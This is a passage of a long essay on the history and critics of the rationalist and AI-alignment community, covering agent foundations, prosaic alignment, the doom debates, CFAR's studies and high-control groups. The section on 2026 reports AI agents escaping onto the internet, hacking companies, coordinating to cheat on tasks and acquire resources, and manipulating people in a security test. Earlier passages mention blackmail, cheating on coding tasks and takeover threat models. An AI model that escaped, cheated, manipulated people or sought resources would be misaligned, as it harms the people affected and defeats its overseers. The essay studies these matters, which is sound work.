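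When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so it is hard to see what they will do. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

1. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then there is a proof that each program cooperates, so each program will find the proof about its opponent.
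3. A FairBot that finds this proof cooperates. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
4. The formal system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The programs don't need to be identical or even written in the same language. But FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score more by defecting. The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which defects against such programs and still cooperates with FairBot.

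The theorem is correct and surprising, but its use in alignment is less clear. FairBot can search through proofs of any length, whereas a modern AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to reason about in this way. One researcher, whose earlier work the paper cites for its main result, calls agent foundations extremely fun but without much connection to the AIs that companies are developing now. Another, after lecturing on the field in Tokyo, asked why people had hardly tried to apply its theories to language models, for instance by checking whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory.

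Ngo defends the field by pointing to the history of science. Before Newton, he says, physics would have seemed too messy for a law as simple as F = ma, and before Darwin, life would have seemed too messy for a theory like evolution. These examples show that a simple theory can underlie a field that seems messy, but not how often this happens, because we remember the fields where someone found one. Ngo accepts that some fields have stayed messy.

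### Prosaic alignment

Christiano worked on agent foundations too, but in a November 2016 essay he argued for starting from existing AI. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls the essay a foundational text for a field that has become increasingly empirical. Christiano thought people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such AI "prosaic AGI". He wrote that we wouldn't know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach us anything that made the problem easier. He therefore rejected the view that useful work had to wait until people knew more about what powerful AI would look like.

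Prosaic alignment researchers train real models and measure what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers can see within weeks whether a change has helped, but not whether a method that works on a model people can check will still work on one that can fool them. In agent foundations, by contrast, theorems hold at any level of ability, but only for machines that fit the definitions.

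### Asking a theory for its predictions

In online conversations that Soares moderated in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how hard alignment would be. Ngo's case, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), starts from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less general ability than people had expected it to need. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to do sufficiently difficult things would have to plan and pursue goals roughly as expected utility theory describes. Ngo asked what predictions this theory of intelligence had made in advance.

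Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong test. He said that Newton's mechanics led astronomers to Neptune, but that probability theory has led to no such discovery and we still trust it. He compared Ngo to someone who asks Newton for a valuable object made with calculus, when they should ask how we know that the planets move as his equations describe. Ngo replied that it is very clear how to apply calculus to mechanics, so people are unlikely to get confused. He thought evolution was a more worrying comparison, because people easily make mistakes when they extend it to subjects such as culture.

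Yudkowsky was right that a piece of mathematics doesn't need to be confirmed by an observation like the discovery of Neptune. The FairBot theorem would be true even if nobody ever wrote a FairBot. But his claim that powerful AI will resemble the agents in the theory is about the world, and no theorem about those agents can establish it. By his own account, the right question is how we know that real AI is close to the abstraction.

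In June 2022, Christiano listed his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, that this could happen soon, and that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. He also agreed that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that nothing learned from earlier experiments and failures would help. Christiano also expected AI to become very useful for alignment research before it could take over. He stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

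In a 2024 post, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking AI, warned that the field's terms can lead researchers to assume things they haven't shown. He borrowed the point from the Sequences, where Yudkowsky mocked programmers who give a piece of code an impressive name and then believe it does what the name suggests. Turner thinks alignment researchers make the same mistake with words like "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network. If we called it "reinforcement", fewer people would assume that the trained network wants more of it. A network might learn to want reward, but researchers need to check this rather than infer it from the word.

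### Ngo's retrospective

In the summer of 2026, Ngo began publishing a history of how the field moved from one style to the other. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He now works on agent foundations, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

Ngo praises the early rationalists for conceptual clarity, by which he mostly means that they could take a simple idea seriously enough to build on it. One example is Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as resources. Ngo finds the argument straightforward, but says no other community could reliably produce or build on work like it. He also credits the rationalists with the idea that a trained system's goals could differ from its training objective. Academic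 machine learning, by contrast, rewarded papers that researchers could defend one at a time, which drew them towards cases where proofs were easy. When Ngo arrived at DeepMind, most researchers he met considered the company's talk of artificial general intelligence an eccentricity.

He mainly criticizes the early rationalists for relying on loose, theoretical arguments about the danger of AI and considering them "far more decisive than was warranted". He partly blames their theory of knowledge, which they claimed superseded ordinary scientific standards, and partly their strong feelings about saving the world. This is the closest he comes to blaming the Sequences. He adds that they put a lot of effort into winning over prestigious people instead of improving the arguments.

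He thinks funders made this worse. Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but didn't accept them, largely because experts hadn't endorsed them. After changing his mind, he still gave most of Open Philanthropy's money to prestigious institutions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Donors had pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, so the $30 million looked like 3% of its funding. But they reportedly gave only about $133 million in total, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth. An estimate of the grant's effect based on the pledges would therefore have been too low by a factor of seven.

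*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the second post in the series, describes how safety researchers helped build the chatbots that started the current race. At OpenAI, Christiano and others developed RLHF, while Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed for larger language models, arguing in part that alignment research needed them. Geoffrey Irving took similar work to DeepMind. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant to have something to align. Ngo says researchers at all three companies justified this work by its effect "on the margin" and often added that someone else would do it anyway, though that someone was usually another safety researcher making the same argument.

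According to a popular argument about "overhangs", faster AI progress now could mean slower progress later, because research that lags behind the available computing power may later catch up in a sudden and dangerous jump. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. In OpenAI's case, that was computing power. But Ngo then heard that its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had used the argument himself, planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

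Christiano, who has defended his work on RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This is good evidence that RLHF made the models more pleasant to use, although it may exaggerate the benefit because the smaller model was trained on the preferences of people like those who judged it. The experiment doesn't show how much later a chatbot as successful as ChatGPT would have appeared without safety researchers.

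Ngo complains that people who said they wanted alignment to advance faster than AI's abilities did the reverse, and that the community didn't hold them to account, though he doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He credits the prosaic researchers with correctly predicting that we could get much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and Christiano with rightly expecting a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. But he thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that aligning a machine might require a deep understanding of intelligence even if building it didn't.

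Ngo now advises researchers to choose as if they were choosing for many people like them, and to say publicly what would change their minds. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of current strategies that he expects to repeat the old mistakes: persuading the US government to take AI much more seriously, building automated alignment researchers, trusting Anthropic too much, and giving up clear thinking about politics in order to fit in. He planned three more posts, on recruiting mainstream machine-learning researchers, why people were afraid to speak out, and these repeated mistakes.

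### The replies to Ngo

Wei Dai thinks Ngo is too kind to the early rationalists. Dai says that for years MIRI planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He considers this a terrible strategy, and says that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that strategy. Ngo asked how he knew MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai cited the plan MIRI stated around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a conversation with someone who had worked there from 2015 to 2017. Several readers disagreed with his account of the plan.

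Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan failed without doing much harm. MIRI never got past the first step, which was to understand agency, so the plan didn't speed up AI development. This is an advantage of theoretical work, but it depended on the theory not working. One reader pointed out that if conceptual insights are as powerful as Ngo says, they should make AI more capable too. A member of a research group in Prague gave an example from early 2023, when the group discussed ways to make language models much more useful, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish these ideas and got almost no credit for withholding them.

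Another reader's simpler explanation for the whole story was that AI's abilities are easier to improve than its alignment. If so, any group that worked on both would have improved AI's abilities more than its alignment, even if the group's members were perfectly honest with themselves. Ngo's history fits this explanation about as well as it fits his own.

The most detailed defence of prosaic work came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check. He agreed that the arguments about overhangs look bad in retrospect, but thought it made sense to study RLHF before anything more elaborate. If researchers test a method in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and the winning answers are good, they can't tell without a comparison to RLHF whether the debate helped or the human judgements would have been enough.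 He also argued that practical uses are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and that Ngo overrates his ability to recognise progress by reasoning about it.

This last point resembles critics' objection to long arguments, since nobody scores a researcher's sense of what is deep. Ngo replied that you learn very little by asking only whether a method works, and that he wants researchers to be as curious about their models as Darwin was about beetles. Some experiments on language models are good science by this standard, and he praises several. He and the defender of prosaic work disagree more about what to look for in experiments than about whether to run them.

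They also disagree about how well things have gone. The head of the oversight team pointed out that current AIs could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Yudkowsky and Soares put their argument to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that companies train goals into an AI rather than designing them, and that predicting those goals is as hard as it would have been to predict from evolution that humans would like ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. Engineers, they say, can test their methods only on machines too weak to overpower us, and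 the methods must then work the first time on a machine that is strong enough. They present much of this argument through parables, including a conversation between two aliens and a long story about an AI called Sable.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say critics tell them it will destroy the world. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems, and that the pair explain new developments after the fact without having predicted them. They argue that if good behaviour might always hide alien motives, we could equally suspect that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

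Barnett and colleagues also criticize the comparison of AI training with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing it learns during its life, whereas the algorithm that trains an AI directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think this is more like how a child learns, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. They expect engineers to make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by fixing problems in one version after another. They also expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft, can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world.

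A commenter replied that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. A model that can't think of a way to deceive its trainers won't deceive them, so its honesty is little evidence of how a model that can would behave. Researchers can show such behaviour in artificial settings, but people then dismiss it for that reason. The commenter is right that a prediction about future machines can follow from sound reasoning before anyone can observe the behaviour. MIRI has also stated its premises more plainly than the book does. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists five key points, including that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. These claims are clear, but no one can yet test them on a superintelligence.

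In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as an AI resorting to blackmail and one cheating on programming tasks, and say that their theory predicts such behaviour. If it does, then good behaviour must count against the theory at least a little, by a rule from the Sequences called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak AI has an 80% chance of seeming friendly if the theory is right and a 95% chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the theory should fall to 46% if the AI seems friendly and rise to 80% if it doesn't. A believer can therefore say that friendliness is weak evidence against the theory, but not that it is no evidence.

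Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but also say it most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely or never happens. If that counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say in advance how much friendly behaviour would change their minds.

### What the models did in 2026

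In November 2025, many people who worried about future AI were fairly satisfied with existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. More troubling evidence emerged in summer 2026.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is a success for the conceptual style of research, because Omohundro had argued long before such systems existed that agents with almost any goal would have a reason to seek resources. It also fits the view of the Mechanize founders, who had named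 cheating as one of the most plausible risks, since these agents could cause trouble without being able to win. But people can fix problems as they appear only if they hear about them, and OpenAI didn't disclose what had happened until the end of July. Its first announcements understated how bad it was.

Also in July, AI agents from Anthropic manipulated people during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, in what Yudkowsky and colleagues call a similar incident. Barnett and colleagues had already responded to evidence of this kind, saying that the bad behaviour listed in the book's appendix was rare, and was human rather than alien. The same answer fits the events of 2026, because people also cheat and manipulate each other.

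A machine can be dangerous without alien goals. One reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human could also cause a disaster, probably for selfish reasons. The incidents are therefore better evidence that AI can be hard to control than that it will have goals no human would have.

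## Criticism from insiders and former insiders

Rationalists began criticising their own project before Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences. The mildest complaint was that training in rationality doesn't achieve much. Later critics said Yudkowsky had misunderstood what rationality is, and some former members said life in the community had seriously harmed them.

### Does the training work?

In *Extreme Rationality*, written in April 2009, Scott Alexander asked what practical gains, such as money, status or scientific discoveries, the techniques on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong bring to people who are already intelligent and know some science. He didn't count the satisfaction of understanding things better. Another LessWrong writer had asked readers to list the benefits they'd noticed, but only a handful answered, and most of their answers weren't very practical. Alexander had gained a lot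 of mental clarity, but he couldn't think of any practical benefit beyond some social uses for evolutionary psychology.

He had several explanations. If people fail mainly because they lack the willpower to carry out their decisions, making better decisions won't help them much. Many people who are careless about politics or religion are already hard-headed about business. People can also be very good at something without using the theory behind it. Good pool players, for example, don't calculate the paths of the balls.

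Alexander guessed that the correlation between this kind of rationality and success was about 0.1. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the more rational half of the population would have about a 53% chance of being in the more successful half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. One reader replied that sensible people still make predictably bad decisions, such as training for years for a well-paid job without looking up their chances of getting it. But a sensible person could look that up without reading the Sequences, so the disagreement is partly about what the Sequences should get credit for.

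CFAR tried to measure the effects of its workshops. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared surveys that 135 people filled in shortly before a workshop with surveys they filled in about a year later. The changes below are in standard deviations, so an improvement of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

| What people reported | Improvement after a year |
|---|---|
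| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| How often they found a useful new technique | 0.34 (from every 98 days to every 59) |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with friendships | No significant change |
| Income and hours worked | No significant change |

The study had no control group. The participants were 27 on average, an age at which many people become more settled anyway, and some may have signed up because they were having a difficult time. Another 61 people filled in the first survey but not the second. A small randomised trial in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems, so those two results are less likely to be flukes.

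Keys learned much less about whether participants' reasoning improved. CFAR tested for four errors, but for three of them it detected no bias in participants before the workshop, so it couldn't have detected an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. 34% got this right before the workshop and 43% a year after it. With only about 60 people in each group, that difference could easily be luck. CFAR would have needed roughly 450 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size.

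The study is therefore fair evidence that people felt better about their lives a year later, but weak evidence that the workshop caused this and almost no evidence that they reasoned better. By 2014, attendees often said that the main benefit was socialising with other alumni, though the survey found no significant gain in their social lives. When CFAR later studied its alumni's effect on the world, it acknowledged that it was hard to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

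### The replication crisis

Many psychology experiments that were famous around 2010 gave different results when other researchers repeated them. In a 1996 study, students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". Researchers who repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing found no effect. Others found that standing in a powerful pose doesn't change people's hormones or their willingness to take risks. A journal retracted a paper claiming that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, because some of its data were fabricated.

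Some readers of the Sequences had hoped that knowing about such effects would let them resist or even use them. Those hopes look foolish now, but the failures did less damage to the Sequences than to the self-improvement culture that grew up around them. The posing and signing studies appeared in 2010 and 2012, after Yudkowsky wrote the posts, so they can't have misled him. He did write about priming, the supposed influence of such cues on behaviour, and many of the more dramatic claims about it have failed.

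The findings Yudkowsky relied on most have held up better. In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated a set of well-known experiments. They confirmed anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates, and the framing effect behind his example of choosing between saving 400 lives and gambling on 500. Two kinds of priming failed to replicate in the same project. The conjunction fallacy and the planning fallacy have also held up well. But even though these biases are real, CFAR's results give little reason to think people can train themselves out of them.

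### Chapman and the post-rationalists

David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, thinks the Sequences start from a mistaken idea of what rationality is. Yudkowsky took much of his view of probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic. Chapman argues that it extends only the simplest kind of logic.

Propositional logic treats each statement as a single unit and joins units with "and", "or" and "not". Its rules therefore don't allow us to infer from "every person has a mother" that Alice has one. Predicate logic allows this inference because it includes terms for individuals and for "all" and "some". The basic rules of probability, like propositional logic, don't include this connection, so someone has to add that if the general statement is true, the one about Alice is certain.

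The difference matters when people generalise. "There is a one in three chance that a bean from this jar is blue" could mean that a third of the beans are blue, or that there is a one in three chance that all of them are. Both interpretations give the same probability that the first bean is blue, but if it is, they give very different probabilities for the second. A person has to decide which interpretation is meant before calculating.

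Chapman is right that Bayes's theorem doesn't contain the rest of logic, but the two can be combined. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to assign probabilities to statements in predicate logic. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about all numbers, and improves them as it computes more. It is far too slow to use in practice.

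Chapman's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that Bayes's theorem spreads confidence over a list of possibilities but doesn't provide the list. If a doctor gives three diseases chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tests rule out the first two, the third goes up to 100%, even if the patient has a fourth disease that the doctor never considered. Adding "something else" to the list helps only a little, because it is hard to say how likely a test result would be if the patient had an unknown disease. Chapman thinks much of the skill in solving a real problem is choosing which categories to use and noticing when they don't fit. Ngo later made a related complaint about inventing theories.

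Rationalists can reply that Solomonoff induction considers every theory that a computer could run. But no computer can carry it out in full, and someone still has to decide what to record as data. Scott Alexander answered Chapman in 2013 with a more modest defence, describing Bayesianism as a middle way between treating beliefs as certain and thinking that, since nothing is certain, any belief is as good as another. The Sequences also include a long series on words and categories, so Yudkowsky did teach people to question how they had framed a problem, though he didn't derive that advice from probability theory. Chapman's criticism works better against the claim that Bayes's theorem is the core of good thinking than against everything rationalists do.

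People often call Chapman a post-rationalist, a label for writers who came through or near the community and rejected that claim. These writers disagree about what should replace it. Chapman still values formal methods and wants people to learn when to use them, an ability he calls meta-rationality. Others lost interest in formal methods and turned to meditation, ritual or chakra balancing. The anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) describes post-rationalists as a loose association of cliques with no shared canon and hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers combined. It accuses them of being deliberately vague to avoid being pinned down. That may be true of some of them, but Chapman's argument about logic is precise enough to check.

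### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, during which she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with her mind. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. She described this four years later in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, after a former member of another organisation, Leverage Research, published an account of what happened there. Taylor knew of at least three other people in the same social circle who had gone into psychiatric hospitals.

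She blames much of this on the atmosphere at work. As MIRI's leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner, the organisation became more secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, saying that discussing it could make it come sooner. She says it isn't surprising that, after more than a year of considering whether a blog post could help to destroy the world, she came to think her own thoughts could. She also felt that solving alignment was uniquely her job, because nobody else seemed to be doing enough.

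One person told Taylor that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better at this kind of reasoning than Yudkowsky. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky would have rejected this argument. It is much the same as Lewis's case for deferring to experts, except that the expert was the community's founder, to whom people could defer even after learning to distrust outside authorities.

In a comment on her post, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander blamed the cluster of psychoses mainly on the ideas and drug use of a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. Alexander added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed. They agreed that several related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of that group. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had unintentionally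 played a part, which Vassar denied.

Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* in December 2021. She said that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that at least two former MIRI employees who hadn't talked with him much had also had psychotic episodes. She thought other things had influenced her more. For instance, her job required her to think seriously about whether a future AI might torture enormous numbers of people, and during her illness she imagined that she had created hell.

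Taylor's former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting her memories. Others at the organisations said that some descriptions of CFAR in the discussion were badly distorted, and a former employee of both MIRI and CFAR was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, of a different kind. Nobody seriously disputes that Taylor and others became ill. The cause is much less certain, because secrecy, frightening ideas, psychedelics and lost sleep all affected the same small group of people at about the same time. Taylor says she isn't sad that she chose MIRI over Google.

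### High-control groups

The most serious harm happened in small groups on the edge of the community. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) reports on interviews with ten people who had been involved with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of them personally, which made people more willing to talk but also means the sample wasn't representative.

The best-known group, the Zizians, is a loose set of vegan anarchists named after a blogger called Ziz. Brennan says people have linked them to six violent deaths. The Ruffian, a newsletter, describes a gun battle in Vermont in which a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died. Another member's parents were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania. The organisation Leverage Research developed its own theory of psychology, and Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Benton House, a shared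 home for young rationalists, is a useful comparison because it went well.

| Group | What reportedly happened | What members believed | How they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians | Several killings | You should always escalate when threatened | Cut off from former friends |
| Leverage Research | Mental health crises, and factions fighting through occult rituals | A theory of the mind would let them transform themselves; some later believed in demons | Worked, lived and dated within the group |
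| Black Lotus | Sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs | People are selfish and constantly deceive each other | Depended on a leader who chose who would answer complaints about him |
| Benton House | Members found jobs and became more independent | Rationality could help to save the world | Learned to program and drive |

Academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary to isolation and control, but most of Brennan's interviewees said that beliefs were the core of the problem and isolation made it worse. The Zizians had argued for their version of decision theory for years before anyone was hurt. One man accused of murdering a witness against them seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading the blog, so direct pressure from the group can hardly explain the alleged murder. Brennan admits that anything said about the group's inner workings is speculative,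 because the group has no former members to interview.

The decision theory doesn't seem to justify violence. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse to pay a blackmailer because blackmailers avoid people they expect to refuse. That reasoning works only if the person making the threat can predict your response and would be deterred by it. A police officer making a routine stop doesn't know the driver's views on decision theory, so a driver who fights back suffers the consequences without having deterred the stop.

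Leverage is better evidence that how people spent their time mattered. Its members shared a founder and an original theory, but teams with a practical goal, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Teams that spent up to ten hours at a time "debugging" each other's minds did much worse. Members of Benton House also believed they were helping to save the world. One of them, Mike Blume, had arrived depressed and unemployed, and the idea that the future depended on him helped him get out of bed and learn to program.

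These comparisons suggest that the habits weren't enough to cause the damage by themselves, though they probably made it worse in groups that had already lost touch with outsiders. Rationalists admire people who act on the full implications of a belief, even when it means breaking ordinary rules. Acting this way can be valuable when friends outside the group can point out a mistake, but it's dangerous when everyone you talk to shares your premises. Calculating consequences can be dangerous for the same reason. Black Lotus's leader convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him seemed worthwhile.

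Nobody knows whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they aren't, and that people just find a murder more interesting when it has a complicated philosophical justification. The Sequences may also have attracted people who were already in trouble and hoped a new way of thinking would help. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the community, to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. Brennan also wants rationalists to talk more about things they should never do, however good the argument. Yudkowsky had taught much the same restraint in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", but some people evidently learned the rest of his teaching without absorbing it.

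### From training individuals to arguing together

Mainstream rationalists also changed their minds about how people become more rational. In its early years, CFAR taught techniques that people could use alone. After the replication crisis, rationalists became less interested in what experiments showed about their minds and more interested in finding flaws in the experiments, such as small samples or researchers who try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Posting such criticisms online improves other people's beliefs as well as the critic's own. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, gradually replaced CFAR as the community's central institution. Many rationalists now think people find the truth together, by publishing their reasoning and letting others criticize it.

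Inviting criticism makes sense if people are bad at seeing their own biases but good at seeing each other's. You may not notice that you're dismissing an idea because you dislike the person who proposed it, but a friend probably will. The approach depends on argument favouring true beliefs over false ones, other things being equal. Its supporters therefore oppose anything that silences people without answering them, and effective altruist organisations have offered large prizes for the best criticism of their work. But tolerating every opinion can also silence people. For example, fewer women will stay to disagree if the first speaker says that women are worse at abstract thought.

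A group also needs members who make different mistakes. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If they all copy the same blog, and it also has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Han thinks rationalist writers have drifted towards this kind of copying. They read the same few books and cite each other's blogs, and Han says the community is turning into a fandom whose members want Scott Alexander's approval. Wei Dai, one of LessWrong's most careful critics of Yudkowsky, has called the site a status game in which people gain standing by showing that others weren't careful enough. That gives people a reason to look for errors, though another commenter replied that people mainly gain status there by writing posts, not by correcting them in the comments.

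Most of the original habits survived the change. Rationalists still state their beliefs as probabilities, admire accurate forecasters and compare options by expected value. They still worry about bias, but are more likely to use procedures that limit its effect. Many of their organisations give job applicants a test and mark it without knowing who wrote it, so that a friendly interview can't sway the decision. If anything, the replication crisis strengthened their distrust of experts, since amateurs had noticed problems that psychology professors had missed. They haven't given up on training individuals either, as CFAR started running workshops again in late 2025.

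The new approach is most demanding for people who trust long arguments. They can still follow a chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion, but they are supposed to show the reasoning to people who disagree before acting on it. They can't do that if they keep their research secret or cut off everyone outside the group.
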